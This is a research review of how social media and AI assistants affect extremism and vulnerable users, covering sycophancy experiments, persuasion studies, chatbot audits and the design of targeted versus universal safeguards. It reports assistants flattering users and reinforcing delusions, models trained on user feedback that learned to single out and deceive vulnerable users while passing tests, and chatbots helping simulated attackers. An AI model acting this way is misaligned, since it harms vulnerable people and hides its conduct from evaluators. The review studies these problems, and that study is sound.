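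The test using local internet failures also has very little data. The paper's summary statistics imply about 300 cases in which a municipality lost its internet for part of a week. At the average rate of attacks, one would expect only about two attacks across all of them. The nationwide Facebook outages are more informative, since they affected nine of the 111 weeks, when one would expect about 270 attacks. But with only nine weeks, an unrelated event in one or two of them could influence the result.

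Müller and Schwarz (2021) later published a peer-reviewed version in the *Journal of the European Economic Association*, which still relies on the timing of outages to establish causality. The study is reasonable but far from conclusive evidence that Facebook made attacks more frequent. It doesn't isolate the ranking algorithm, since an outage stops people from messaging and organizing as well as from seeing recommended posts. It also has no data on what the attackers had read. Müller and Schwarz say they do not think social media creates such crimes "out of thin air", and that it is one of many sources that spread hatred.

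If they are right, Facebook could have contributed to hundreds of attacks without making the average German any more hostile to refugees. Nyhan worries about this kind of mobilization.

### Devoted audiences as a source of income

A small audience can also keep extreme content available to everyone. Suppose 2,000 people each pay $5 a month to someone who posts extreme videos for free. They are fewer than one in 100,000 American adults, but they provide $120,000 a year, enough for the video maker to work full time. Anyone, including a teenager who would never have paid, can then find the videos through a search or a recommendation.

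Advertising could have a similar effect. If advertising income roughly follows viewing time, the few people who do most of the watching on extremist channels also generate most of those channels' income. A producer who depends on them has a reason to make what they like, even if milder videos would appeal to more people.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that platforms can influence what people see by changing these incentives, and that cutting off payments for a type of content would probably lead people to make less of it. How much less is uncertain, because some producers care more about their cause than about money, and others could collect donations elsewhere.

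### The reply to the "narrow fringe"

In June 2024, *Nature* published Budak and colleagues' review and, in the same issue, a commentary with nearly the opposite message. According to Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’*, the commentary called online misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. Critics of the review have since made three main arguments, mostly about false content.

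One argument is that low exposure figures depend on a narrow definition of misinformation. Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* that misinformation is common enough to matter under any reasonably inclusive definition. Jennifer Allen and David Rand, who wrote the Scientific American article, give an example from their own research. Misleading coverage of rare deaths after COVID vaccination, much of it from reputable newspapers, had nearly 50 times as much impact on vaccine hesitancy in the US as posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false.

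Nyhan rejects this broader definition of misinformation. In an article published by the Pulitzer Center, he said it was not useful to apply the term to one of those newspaper stories. The disagreement matters less for extreme content, because a misleading headline about vaccines doesn't promote hatred or violence, whether or not it counts as misinformation. If anything, Allen and Rand's result suggests that fringe sources are a small part of the problem.

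The critics' second argument, which is more relevant to extremism, is that counting the people who see a post misses everyone who hears its message later. In *Thinking Clearly About Misinformation*, Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues compare a false narrative to a river that is fed by several streams and then splits into new channels. The narrative can reach people who never saw the original claims, including through news organizations that would not cite the sources of those claims.

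Berger (2024), an extremism researcher, made a similar case in an angry response to press coverage of the review. Politicians and television journalists are among the heaviest users of social media, and they repeat what they find there. When someone repeats a tweet on television, the tweet's view count understates its reach. Budak and colleagues blame political elites and traditional media for much of the spread of false claims, but Berger objects that they ignore where those elites may have got the claims.

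Berger lists serious consequences, including the return of measles, bomb threats against children's hospitals, and an estimated 232,000 American deaths linked to COVID vaccine hesitancy. These harms are real, but the list does not show how much online content contributed to each. Berger accepts that politicians and television were clearly the biggest factor in the belief that the 2020 election was stolen.

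The third argument, from Tay and colleagues, is that distrust of institutions and exposure to false claims can both be causes, just as a fire needs both oxygen and a match. They are answering defenders of the "narrow fringe" view, who often say that people who already distrust institutions seek out false claims, so the claims are only a symptom. A person's distrust does not excuse whoever supplied the lie. Tay and colleagues add that content aimed at vulnerable people should concern us if it could harm them or others, even when overall consumption is low.

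Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, agree that misinformation should not be ignored and that it shapes which false beliefs people adopt. But they doubt that it causes the behaviour blamed on it. In their view, problems such as polarization and mistrust lead people both to accept false claims about vaccines and to refuse vaccination. If the false claims disappeared, Tay and colleagues would expect more people to get vaccinated, whereas Altay and Mercier's account implies that most of those who refuse would find another reason.

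Budak and colleagues had already conceded part of the critics' case by calling the evidence linking social media to hate crimes worrying. They respond to examples of serious harm by recommending more attention to the heaviest consumers. This is a good response to the bomb threats, because a single caller can threaten a hospital even if almost everyone else in the country is appalled. Such a threat is evidence of danger from a few people and doesn't show that the public has become more extreme.

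A small average effect is weaker evidence against serious harm when the few people affected influence everyone else. If supersharers, hostile commenters and television guests gradually make hateful claims seem normal, the views of people who never watch an extremist channel could change too. In Donati and Song's survey experiment, a few comments moved opinion in the short term. To find out whether such changes last and add up, researchers would have to follow whole communities for years, including people who never use the platform.

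## Who is at risk in conversations with AI assistants?

A tiny share of people who use AI assistants (general chatbots such as ChatGPT and companion apps such as Replika) show signs of psychosis, suicidal planning or emotional dependence. In tests, assistants gave their most worrying replies to simulated users with psychosis or mania. In experiments, brief conversations with assistants have also changed ordinary people's opinions. None of this research measured whether assistants lead people to support hatred or violence.

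### How an assistant differs from a feed

A feed shows content as soon as someone opens the app, whereas an assistant mostly responds to what its user brings up. Someone who asks only for recipes is very unlikely to get a reply about a Jewish conspiracy. Harm should therefore be concentrated among people who raise hostile ideas themselves, though not all of them will be committed extremists. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, describes several routes to extremist content. A person exploring a political question may come across an extremist idea by accident, someone who already believes a conspiracy theory may ask for confirmation, and someone considering violence may look for reassurance.

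An assistant writes each reply for one person. A feed can only show existing videos to a man who has lost his job, but an assistant can connect a conspiracy theory to his dismissal and answer his doubts one by one. If it stores earlier conversations, it can return to the theory a week later. Memory may also make it more agreeable, since *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models often agree more with users when they have a record of previous exchanges.

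Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or against the users' own interests. It arises partly because developers use people's ratings of replies to train models, and those ratings can reward agreement over accuracy, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues explain in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). Dukić and colleagues cite an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT was ten times as likely to respond affirmatively as critically. Much of that agreement may have been deserved, because most of what people tell a chatbot is probably unobjectionable.

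Sycophancy could concentrate harm among people with extreme views or spread it to people with mild ones. A sycophantic assistant would confirm a racist's racism, but it could also make a mild conservative and a mild liberal surer of their views. Those last two shifts would cancel out in an average across users.

Nobody else is present in a conversation with an AI assistant, whereas on social media a cousin can object to a conspiracy theory or a stranger can report it. Dukić and colleagues call a private exchange without such interruptions a "closed loop" and argue that grievances can grow there unchallenged. But privacy also removes some dangers. Having friends who break rules or hold radical views is among the stronger correlates of radical behaviour in Wolfowicz and colleagues' reviews, and an assistant doesn't introduce its user to such people. Hateful claims in a private conversation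 also can't reach others the way supersharers' tweets can, unless the user repeats them elsewhere.

An assistant could most easily affect large numbers of people through its everyday replies. One model may answer hundreds of millions of people, so a slight slant in how it describes immigration would reach many who had never looked for political content. They may also trust the assistant more than a stranger's post. People tend to attribute understanding to a machine that writes fluently, even when they know it is a machine. This tendency, called the "ELIZA effect", is not limited to lonely or troubled users.

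### How rare are the warning signs?

The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company looked for three kinds of warning sign and reported how many of its weekly users, and how many of their messages, showed each one:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
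| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two figures for suicide have slightly different definitions. The share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, according to a press report that Sharma and colleagues cite. That implies about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.2 million showed each of the other signs. These groups overlap. The yearly number would be higher if different people showed these signs in different weeks.

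These figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. People with psychosis use chatbots for the same reasons as everyone else, and some will mention their symptoms. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve. Its detection system cannot catch enough of the real cases without also raising some false alarms, and when a sign is this rare, even a small error rate can greatly change the total.

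Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has published figures on conversations rather than users. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic at the time, used Claude models to analyse 1.5 million conversations on the company's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their moral judgments with the assistant's, or leading them to act against their own values.

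The most common severe problem was that the assistant could distort a user's sense of reality, for example by agreeing that the government is plotting against them. This appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). About one in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis.

Roughly 720 conversations (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most continued to hold the belief. The researchers think the true rate is probably higher, because people may act on a false belief without mentioning it to the assistant.

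The severe category is also hard to measure. In a validation test, the Claude model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. But the scale has only four levels, and "moderate" is just one level below "severe". Because the severe category contains fewer than one conversation in 1,000, errors of one level could change the estimate a lot.

The two companies' similar percentages are not comparable, because OpenAI reports a share of users and Anthropic a share of conversations. Someone who had 50 alarming conversations in a week would count once in OpenAI's figure and 50 times in Anthropic's. Neither company reports how many of these conversations came from the same people, so we don't know whether they are as concentrated among a few people as the viewing of extremist channels was in Chen and colleagues' YouTube panel.

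Neither set of figures measures extremism. Sharma and colleagues excluded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, which would probably remove anyone asking for help with an attack. The persecution stories they describe involve surveillance by relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies, and believing such a story is different from hating a group. Distress is also a poor proxy for extremism, since depression did not correlate with radical attitudes in Wolfowicz and colleagues' 2021 review.

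In the Anthropic study, disempowering conversations were more common when the user was vulnerable or relied heavily on Claude. Among such conversations, signs of actual harm were more common when users treated Claude as an authority or had become emotionally attached to it. But these links may be partly circular, because a Claude model judged both the user's state and the harm from the same transcript.

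Risk also varied with the subject of the conversation. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The same person might be at little risk while debugging a program and at much greater risk while asking about a breakup, so counting "vulnerable users" as a fixed group would miss this variation.

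"AI psychosis" is an informal name for losing touch with reality during heavy use of a chatbot. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of the cases at one large medical centre involved people having their first episode of psychosis. This does not by itself show that first-episode patients are at higher risk, because they may be younger than other patients and use chatbots more. To test that, the 61% would have to be compared with the share of first-episode patients among all psychosis patients who use chatbots.

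Harrison Dupré's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (2026) describes an analysis which found that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs, including dangerous ones. The researchers chose people who were already delusional, so the finding shows how badly these conversations can go, but not how often chatbots make people delusional.

### Effects on ordinary people

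In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested people who had shown no sign of illness. In three experiments with 3,285 participants, people discussed political topics such as gun control with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased.

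The agreeable chatbots made people more extreme mainly by presenting one-sided facts, while people enjoyed them mainly for the validation. If this holds outside the laboratory, a friendly companion app would not necessarily make anyone more extreme, as long as it also mentioned the evidence on the other side.

Assistants may have a similar effect even when they aren't instructed to flatter. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to work out a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. An unmodified chatbot made people more confident in wrong answers and less likely to find the right one, to about the same degree as a chatbot designed to confirm their guesses. Because the puzzle had none of the emotional pull of politics, the result suggests that people can become overconfident even when they have no personal stake in the answer.

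A chatbot's agreement can also affect how people treat each other. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments on personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants in total. In the first, people read about a conflict and saw a reply that either took their side or reflected what most people thought. In the second, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair the relationship. They also made people surer that they were in the right, by about 62% in the first experiment and 25% in the second.

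These experiments tested assistants that agree with people, but assistants can also try to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them. On average, the models moved their opinions by roughly nine points on a 100-point scale. In the conversations that the researchers followed up, more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

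Giving the models personal information about the participant made them less than one point more persuasive. Prompting them to give plenty of facts and evidence worked much better, although the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The small effect of personal information weakens the idea that assistants are dangerous because they tailor their arguments. If much the same argument works on almost everyone, persuasion is a risk for the general public as well as for people with unusual vulnerabilities.

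The persuasion effect is several times the size of the two-point changes in feelings toward the other party that Piccardi and colleagues found on X. But the two numbers measure different things, and it is easier to change someone's opinion on a policy they have hardly thought about than their feelings about their opponents. The participants also had to discuss politics with a model that researchers had told to persuade them, and someone who uses an assistant to plan holidays might not have a similar conversation all year.

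Sycophancy and deliberate persuasion would affect different people. An agreeable assistant strengthens its user's existing views, so it would be most dangerous to someone whose views are already hateful. A persuasive assistant can also move people who disagree with it, which makes it more useful to a company or government that wants to influence a whole population. The experiments on both covered mainstream politics and everyday disputes, so they don't show how people respond to hateful arguments. Like the experiments on feeds, they report mainly averages.

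### Models that learn to single out a few users

Researchers set each chatbot's behaviour in the sycophancy experiments, but an assistant can also learn to treat some users differently from others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models to win approval, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who would reward them for it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving appropriately with the rest.

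Testing could easily miss such a model. A test with 20 randomly chosen users would have a two-in-three chance of including none of the 2%. Extra safety training, and using another model to filter out bad examples, helped in some of the researchers' settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler. The 2% is the researchers' assumption for the simulation, not an estimate of how many real people are vulnerable.

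Later evidence from real users supports part of this account. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Training a model only to win user approval could therefore make such conversations more common.

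The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts the replies people would favour and helps to train assistants. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes rated the more disempowering of two replies higher. Disempowering conversations became more common in the feedback data during 2025, especially after May. The researchers don't know why. The kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed, for example, or users may have come to trust assistants more.

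OpenAI had a related problem in 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model. Dukić and colleagues describe concerns that the model had become so agreeable that it validated negative emotions and reinforced harmful beliefs. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. But the model flattered users in general, and none of this later evidence shows that a widely used assistant has learned to identify vulnerable people and manipulate them.

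The experiments on ordinary people and the simulation of vulnerable ones are compatible. If an assistant flatters everyone equally, the harm depends on how each person responds. If it has learned whom it can manipulate, vulnerable people also receive worse replies than others. A feed can similarly show worse content to vulnerable people, as in the example of the girl who worried about her weight.

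### How assistants reply to hostile and vulnerable users

Other researchers have posed as particular kinds of user to see how assistants respond. These tests measure the replies, not their effects on people. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* (Slachmuijlder, 2026) makes this point about the ISD report, which found that Claude often tried to calm hostile conversations. Such findings do not show whether Claude can draw anyone away from extremism, or whether a chatbot that gives alarming replies has radicalised anyone.

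For the ISD report, two analysts played the part of users. Dukić and colleagues ran 180 conversations about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants across ten assistants, with up to ten exchanges in each conversation. They scored 1,800 replies from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk) and counted scores of 4 or more as higher-risk.

The choice of assistant mattered far more than the topic. Arya, a chatbot from the fringe social network Gab, gave 162 higher-risk replies out of 180, and often added conspiracy theories that the user had not mentioned. The nine mainstream assistants together gave 54 out of 1,620 replies, or one in 30. Two of them, the companion app Nomi and Google's Gemini, accounted for 36 of the 54, while ChatGPT and Claude gave none.

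People who choose Arya probably share its politics already, so its replies may mostly reach a small and willing audience. Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, has warned that extremists could build "terrorist chatbots" to draw people in, as Allen reported in *You Talkin’ to Me?* (2025). Dukić and colleagues cite Hall's work for a different point, that mainstream assistants may be the greater danger because so many people use them.

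Suppose, for example, that Arya writes 100,000 replies to prompts like those in the test, and the mainstream general-purpose assistants write 10 million (both numbers are invented). At the rates ISD found, Arya would produce 90,000 higher-risk replies and the others about 190,000.

The analysts also posed as users at three stages of radicalisation. The table shows how the mainstream assistants responded to each, based on about 540 replies per stage. "Uncritical agreement" means the assistant accepted the user's claims without challenging them.

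| The user the analysts played | Average risk score | Uncritical agreement | Higher-risk replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious or aggrieved, but without extremist views | 1.8 | 25.2% | 23 |
| Already holds extremist views | 1.6 | 14.3% | 12 |
| Holds extremist views and is considering harmful action | 1.7 | 19.8% | 19 |

The assistants agreed uncritically most often with the user who was not yet an extremist. This result is among the more worrying for ordinary people because it suggests that assistants push back more readily against obvious hatred than against the complaints that can lead to it. Part of the difference may be that a curious user's milder claims are easier to accept. The differences in higher-risk replies are also small, and replies within one conversation are not independent.

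Companion apps scored worse than general-purpose assistants, averaging 2.0 compared with 1.5. But the analysts had set up the companions as friends with traits including "edgy" and "judgement-free", which could explain some of the gap. Average risk among the mainstream assistants rose from 1.6 in the first exchange to 2.1 in the tenth. Safeguards may weaken in longer conversations, but the rise may also reflect the method, since analysts could write their own follow-up prompts to press an assistant harder when they noticed a weakness.

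A separate audit, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), compared simulated users with different mental health problems. A language model simulated 30 kinds of user, each with one of five vulnerabilities and one of six aims, such as seeking agreement or help with a risky plan. These users held 810 conversations with nine assistants, and another language model scored the replies for concerning behaviour.

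AI assistants' replies were most concerning for users with psychosis or mania, less so for those with depression or insecure attachment, and least for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Replies also became more concerning as conversations went on, most steeply for users with psychosis or mania. Psychologically healthy users with the same six aims received significantly less concerning replies.

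The researchers think the risk is greatest when assistant behaviour that usually helps people worsens a particular illness. For example, an assistant's enthusiasm about a business plan might encourage someone who is discouraged, but it could lead a person with mania to spend their savings. This fits Valkenburg and Peter's differential susceptibility model.

The audit cannot show how often such conversations happen, because the researchers told the simulated users to provoke unsafe replies, and a conversation could end as soon as the user succeeded. None of the profiles described an extremist, although the beliefs about threats that are common in psychosis could overlap with extremist beliefs.

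Another weakness of the comparison between assistants is that Claude models played the users and judged the replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores. The researchers repeated the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an OpenAI model in both roles. Claude's score rose from 1.02 to 1.9 on a ten-point scale, still below the 3.02 that the next-best assistant had received in the original audit. They conclude that using related models did not explain Claude's result. That is probably right, but they repeated the test only for Claude, and the OpenAI model might have scored the other assistants differently too.

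Experts often disagree about which replies are harmful. In the clinical audit, pairs of human annotators rated the same replies, and their scores correlated at only 0.41. The clinicians who helped OpenAI evaluate ChatGPT agreed 71% to 77% of the time. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, had the same difficulty when it tested 11 chatbots for their potential to encourage violent extremism. Its adviser Mackenzie Rice said in an interview in Jankowicz's *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (2026) that a chatbot failed a scenario if most judges decided it had, because requiring unanimity would not have allowed for their different views of acceptable risk.

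Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, studied conversations with real users rather than simulated ones. They analysed 145 transcripts donated by users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. They also studied 110 people who talked once a week for four weeks with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A language model classified the users' messages by the type of vulnerability they showed and the chatbots' replies by the type of response.

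GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, while Replika asked questions and offered warmth. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. When the distress came from within rather than from an outside event, it increasingly set boundaries or referred people to outside help instead of challenging what they said. A referral may be what a suicidal person needs, but it does little to correct a false belief.

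The researchers also found that GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of people with high levels of depression, anxiety and loneliness, and that Replika gave more advice to people strongly attached to it. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that assistants treat vulnerable people differently in real life, but Chu and colleagues consider the comparisons exploratory, and participants chose which transcripts to donate. The language model that classified the replies also found only about a third of those in which human coders saw pushback, a boundary or a referral, so vulnerable users may have met more resistance than it recorded.

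## Should safeguards in AI assistants target the few or cover everyone?

A universal safeguard protects every user of an AI assistant in the same way, for example by training the assistant not to flatter anybody. A targeted safeguard acts only when a person, an account or a conversation shows signs of risk. Universal safeguards are usually the better choice for how an assistant answers, since most people lose little if it flatters them less or refuses to help plan an attack. Bans and reports to the police have to be targeted, but people planning violence are so rare that even an accurate detector would mostly flag people who aren't planning any.

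### Few people at high risk, many at low risk

The argument for targeting safeguards is that the risks are concentrated among a small share of users. Well under 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning, and Budak and colleagues want social media platforms to focus on the few heaviest consumers of harmful content. If an assistant refused to discuss terrorism with anyone, hundreds of millions of people would lose a source of information to avoid encouraging a handful.

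Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, made the classic case for covering everyone in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985). He argued that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. The risk is much higher for older mothers, but women under 30 had about half of the affected babies because they had most of the babies overall.

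The same reasoning can apply to an assistant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it has 100 million users, and that 10,000 of them each have a 1% chance of coming to serious harm in a year because of their conversations with it. They would account for about 100 cases. The other users outnumber them by about 10,000 to one, so they would also account for about 100 cases if each had a one-in-a-million chance. In this example, Rose's argument holds unless the high-risk users are more than 10,000 times as likely to come to harm as everyone else.

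The case for covering everyone almost certainly holds for changes of opinion. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, agreeable chatbots made ordinary people's political attitudes more extreme, and nobody is 10,000 times as persuadable as the average person. A safeguard that protected only an unusually persuadable few would miss most of the persuasion.

Violence is different because someone with no wish to hurt anybody poses almost no risk for a flattering assistant to increase. A user who describes his hatred of the pupils at a particular school and then asks for its layout may well be 10,000 times as dangerous as the average user. That judgment rests on what he has written, which distinguishes dangerous users much better than personal traits such as a criminal record.

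Rose also pointed out that comparing individuals can hide the effect of an exposure they all share. If everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he wrote, we would conclude from such studies that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Similarly, if all users talk to the same sycophantic model, a developer who compares those who came to harm with those who didn't will find only differences between the users, such as loneliness or a history of psychosis. The developer might conclude that the users were the problem, even if a less agreeable model would have harmed far fewer of them.

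The New Republic argues that companies have prepared for people who set out to misuse a chatbot but not for people who are misled by one. Its main example is Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who used Google's Gemini to plan travel and help with writing. According to his family's lawsuit, Gemini convinced him in 2025 that federal agents were suppressing evidence of AI consciousness, and sent him to Miami's airport to destroy a truck. No truck appeared, and he later killed himself. Google replied that the conversations were part of a long role-play and that its models are not perfect.

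If the lawsuit's account is right, screening users for extremist views would not have identified Gavalas when he began, because he developed the dangerous beliefs during the conversations. Monitoring the conversations might have detected those beliefs later. A model that refused to play a persecuted, conscious machine with any user would have protected him from the start, but it would also have denied that kind of fiction to people who enjoy it.

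Rose acknowledged that universal measures offer very little to each person. Most users would gain nothing noticeable from an assistant that ended every conversation after an hour, and many would resent it. A small burden on 100 million people can also outweigh a large benefit to 100. The best candidates for universal safeguards are therefore changes that ordinary users would hardly notice or would welcome, such as fewer false claims.

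### Why a detector mostly flags the wrong people

Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, and one in 10,000 of them, or 10,000 people, is seriously considering violence. Suppose also that its detector flags 90% of those people (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). These figures are hypothetical, and the detector's accuracy is generous for a task on which human experts often disagree.

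The detector correctly flags 9,000 of the 10,000 people of concern. It also flags 1% of the other 99,990,000 users, or about a million people. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are of concern, is therefore 0.9%, even though it classifies 99% of harmless users correctly.

The table shows how better specificity and a second check would affect the results. Each check has 90% sensitivity, and with two checks, a person is flagged only if both checks flag them.

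| Detection system | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 99% specificity | 9,000 | 999,900 | 0.9% |
| One check, 99.9% specificity | 9,000 | 99,990 | 8.3% |
| Two independent checks, each with 99% specificity | 8,100 | 9,999 | 45% |
| Two independent checks, each with 99.9% specificity | 8,100 | 100 | 99% |

A second check greatly reduces false alarms, but it raises the number of people of concern who are missed from 1,000 to 1,900. It also works this well only if the checks are independent, meaning that they make unrelated mistakes. A human reviewer who reads the same transcript as the software can make the same mistakes, such as flagging a novelist's realistic dialogue or a teenager's dark joke. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed 10% of the first check's false alarms instead of 1%, about 100,000 harmless people would remain flagged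 and the positive predictive value would fall from 45% to 7.5%.

Human review also takes time. If the first detector in the table produced its million flags every week and each took five minutes to read, the company would need about 2,100 full-time reviewers.

Flags are more often correct when the problem is more common. At a prevalence of 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning, about 12% of flags from the same single check would be correct. Actual attackers are much rarer than one in 10,000. The New Republic cites researchers who have documented at least five cases worldwide in which lone extremists consulted chatbots before an attack. Others have surely gone unrecorded, but ChatGPT alone handled more than 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025.

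A detector can readily raise alarms about ordinary use, as a recent field study shows. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that sends each chatbot reply to another company's model to check for 14 kinds of problem, including flattery, false claims and privacy risks. Over two weeks, it flagged more than 43% of the replies that 45 frequent users received. The researchers reserved the "high" risk level for immediate and material threats, yet the model gave that rating to 133 of 3,503 replies in the second week. Some of these warnings may have been justified, such as those about an exposed password, but it is hard to believe that one reply in 26 posed such a threat.

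On 100 conversations that the researchers had labelled in advance, the model agreed with them 75% of the time about whether there was any problem. They were not trying to build the best possible classifier, but an independent human annotator agreed with them only 71% of the time. Measuring a specificity of 99% requires a right answer to compare against, which is doubtful when careful readers disagree this often.

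A detector with a low positive predictive value can still be useful, because the harm of a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. Showing a helpline number to a million people who don't need it wastes a few seconds of each person's time, whereas sending the police to their homes would be intolerable.

### Matching the response to the evidence

The simplest way to trigger a safeguard is by topic. An assistant can leave operational details out of every answer about explosives without recording who asked. But a rule based only on topic applies equally to a historian of Nazism and a neo-Nazi.

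A conversation provides more context than a single message. A question about rifles is more worrying after ten messages about hating one's classmates. Account history can reveal a pattern across weeks that no single conversation shows. However, the company has to store and analyse much more personal information, and it loses sight of the pattern if the person opens a new account.

Age is a cruder trigger for safeguards because it applies to millions of teenagers who are in no danger. But a developer can use it without deciding that any particular teenager is disturbed or dangerous.

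The strength of the evidence should match the damage a mistake would do:

| Response | What a mistake costs the user | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer differently, for example without operational detail | Some useful information | The topic of one message |
| Challenge a false or hateful claim | A few sentences of unwanted argument | The claim itself |
| Refer the user to help | An unnecessary phone number, and perhaps offence | Weak signs in a conversation |
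| Limit features such as role-play | Part of the service, until someone corrects the error | Age, or repeated signs |
| Ban the account | The whole service and the saved conversations | A clear violation that a person has confirmed |
| Alert family or police | Privacy, reputation and possibly safety | Specific signs of serious danger, after careful human review |

For the first two responses, an assistant hardly needs to identify dangerous people, because it can react to the request or the claim, whoever makes it. Many assistants don't yet do this reliably. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots by posing as users interested in violence. The scenarios included school shootings, assassinations and attacks on synagogues, and the prompts contained clues such as racist remarks and the slang of "incels", men who blame women for their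 lack of sexual relationships.

Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and only Claude consistently discouraged the user, in 76% of responses. Most of the chatbots helped users who had signalled their intentions, which suggests that the most urgent problem was not a failure to identify dangerous people.

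A later test covered many more systems. Kitson (2026) reports in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* that the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 AI systems with hundreds of prompts imitating terrorist organizers, and that 60% of the systems failed.

Tests that only simulate attackers don't measure how refusals affect people with legitimate questions. An assistant that refused every question about weapons, crime or politics would get a perfect score. Testers also need to pose as deer hunters, crime writers and worried parents who ask similar questions.

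### What the companies do now

OpenAI combines the two approaches. In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), the company says it trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions that could enable violence and to leave operational detail out of factual answers about violence, whoever is asking.

The targeted safeguards begin with automated systems that scan what users write and do for signs of a violation. Trained staff then review what the software flags, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, refer it for deeper investigation or ban the user, who can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others.

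The New Republic objects that OpenAI decides for itself what "imminent and credible" means, with little public information about how it reached the definition. Outsiders can't judge the results either. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. It doesn't give the number of OpenAI's own referrals to the police over violence. Researchers would need that number and the outcome of each case to estimate how often such referrals are right.

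The most widely applied targeted measure is age prediction. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from how long the account has existed, the times of day it is used, patterns of activity and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists general topics of conversation. Accounts that seem to belong to minors get a version designed to reduce exposure to graphic violence, to sexual, romantic or violent role-play, and to content promoting unhealthy dieting. OpenAI also uses this version when it isn't confident about someone's age.

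ChatGPT's age-detection system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Keegan in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. It also mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version who object to giving more personal details to leave it. They can send a selfie or, in some countries, an identity document to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and never shares them.

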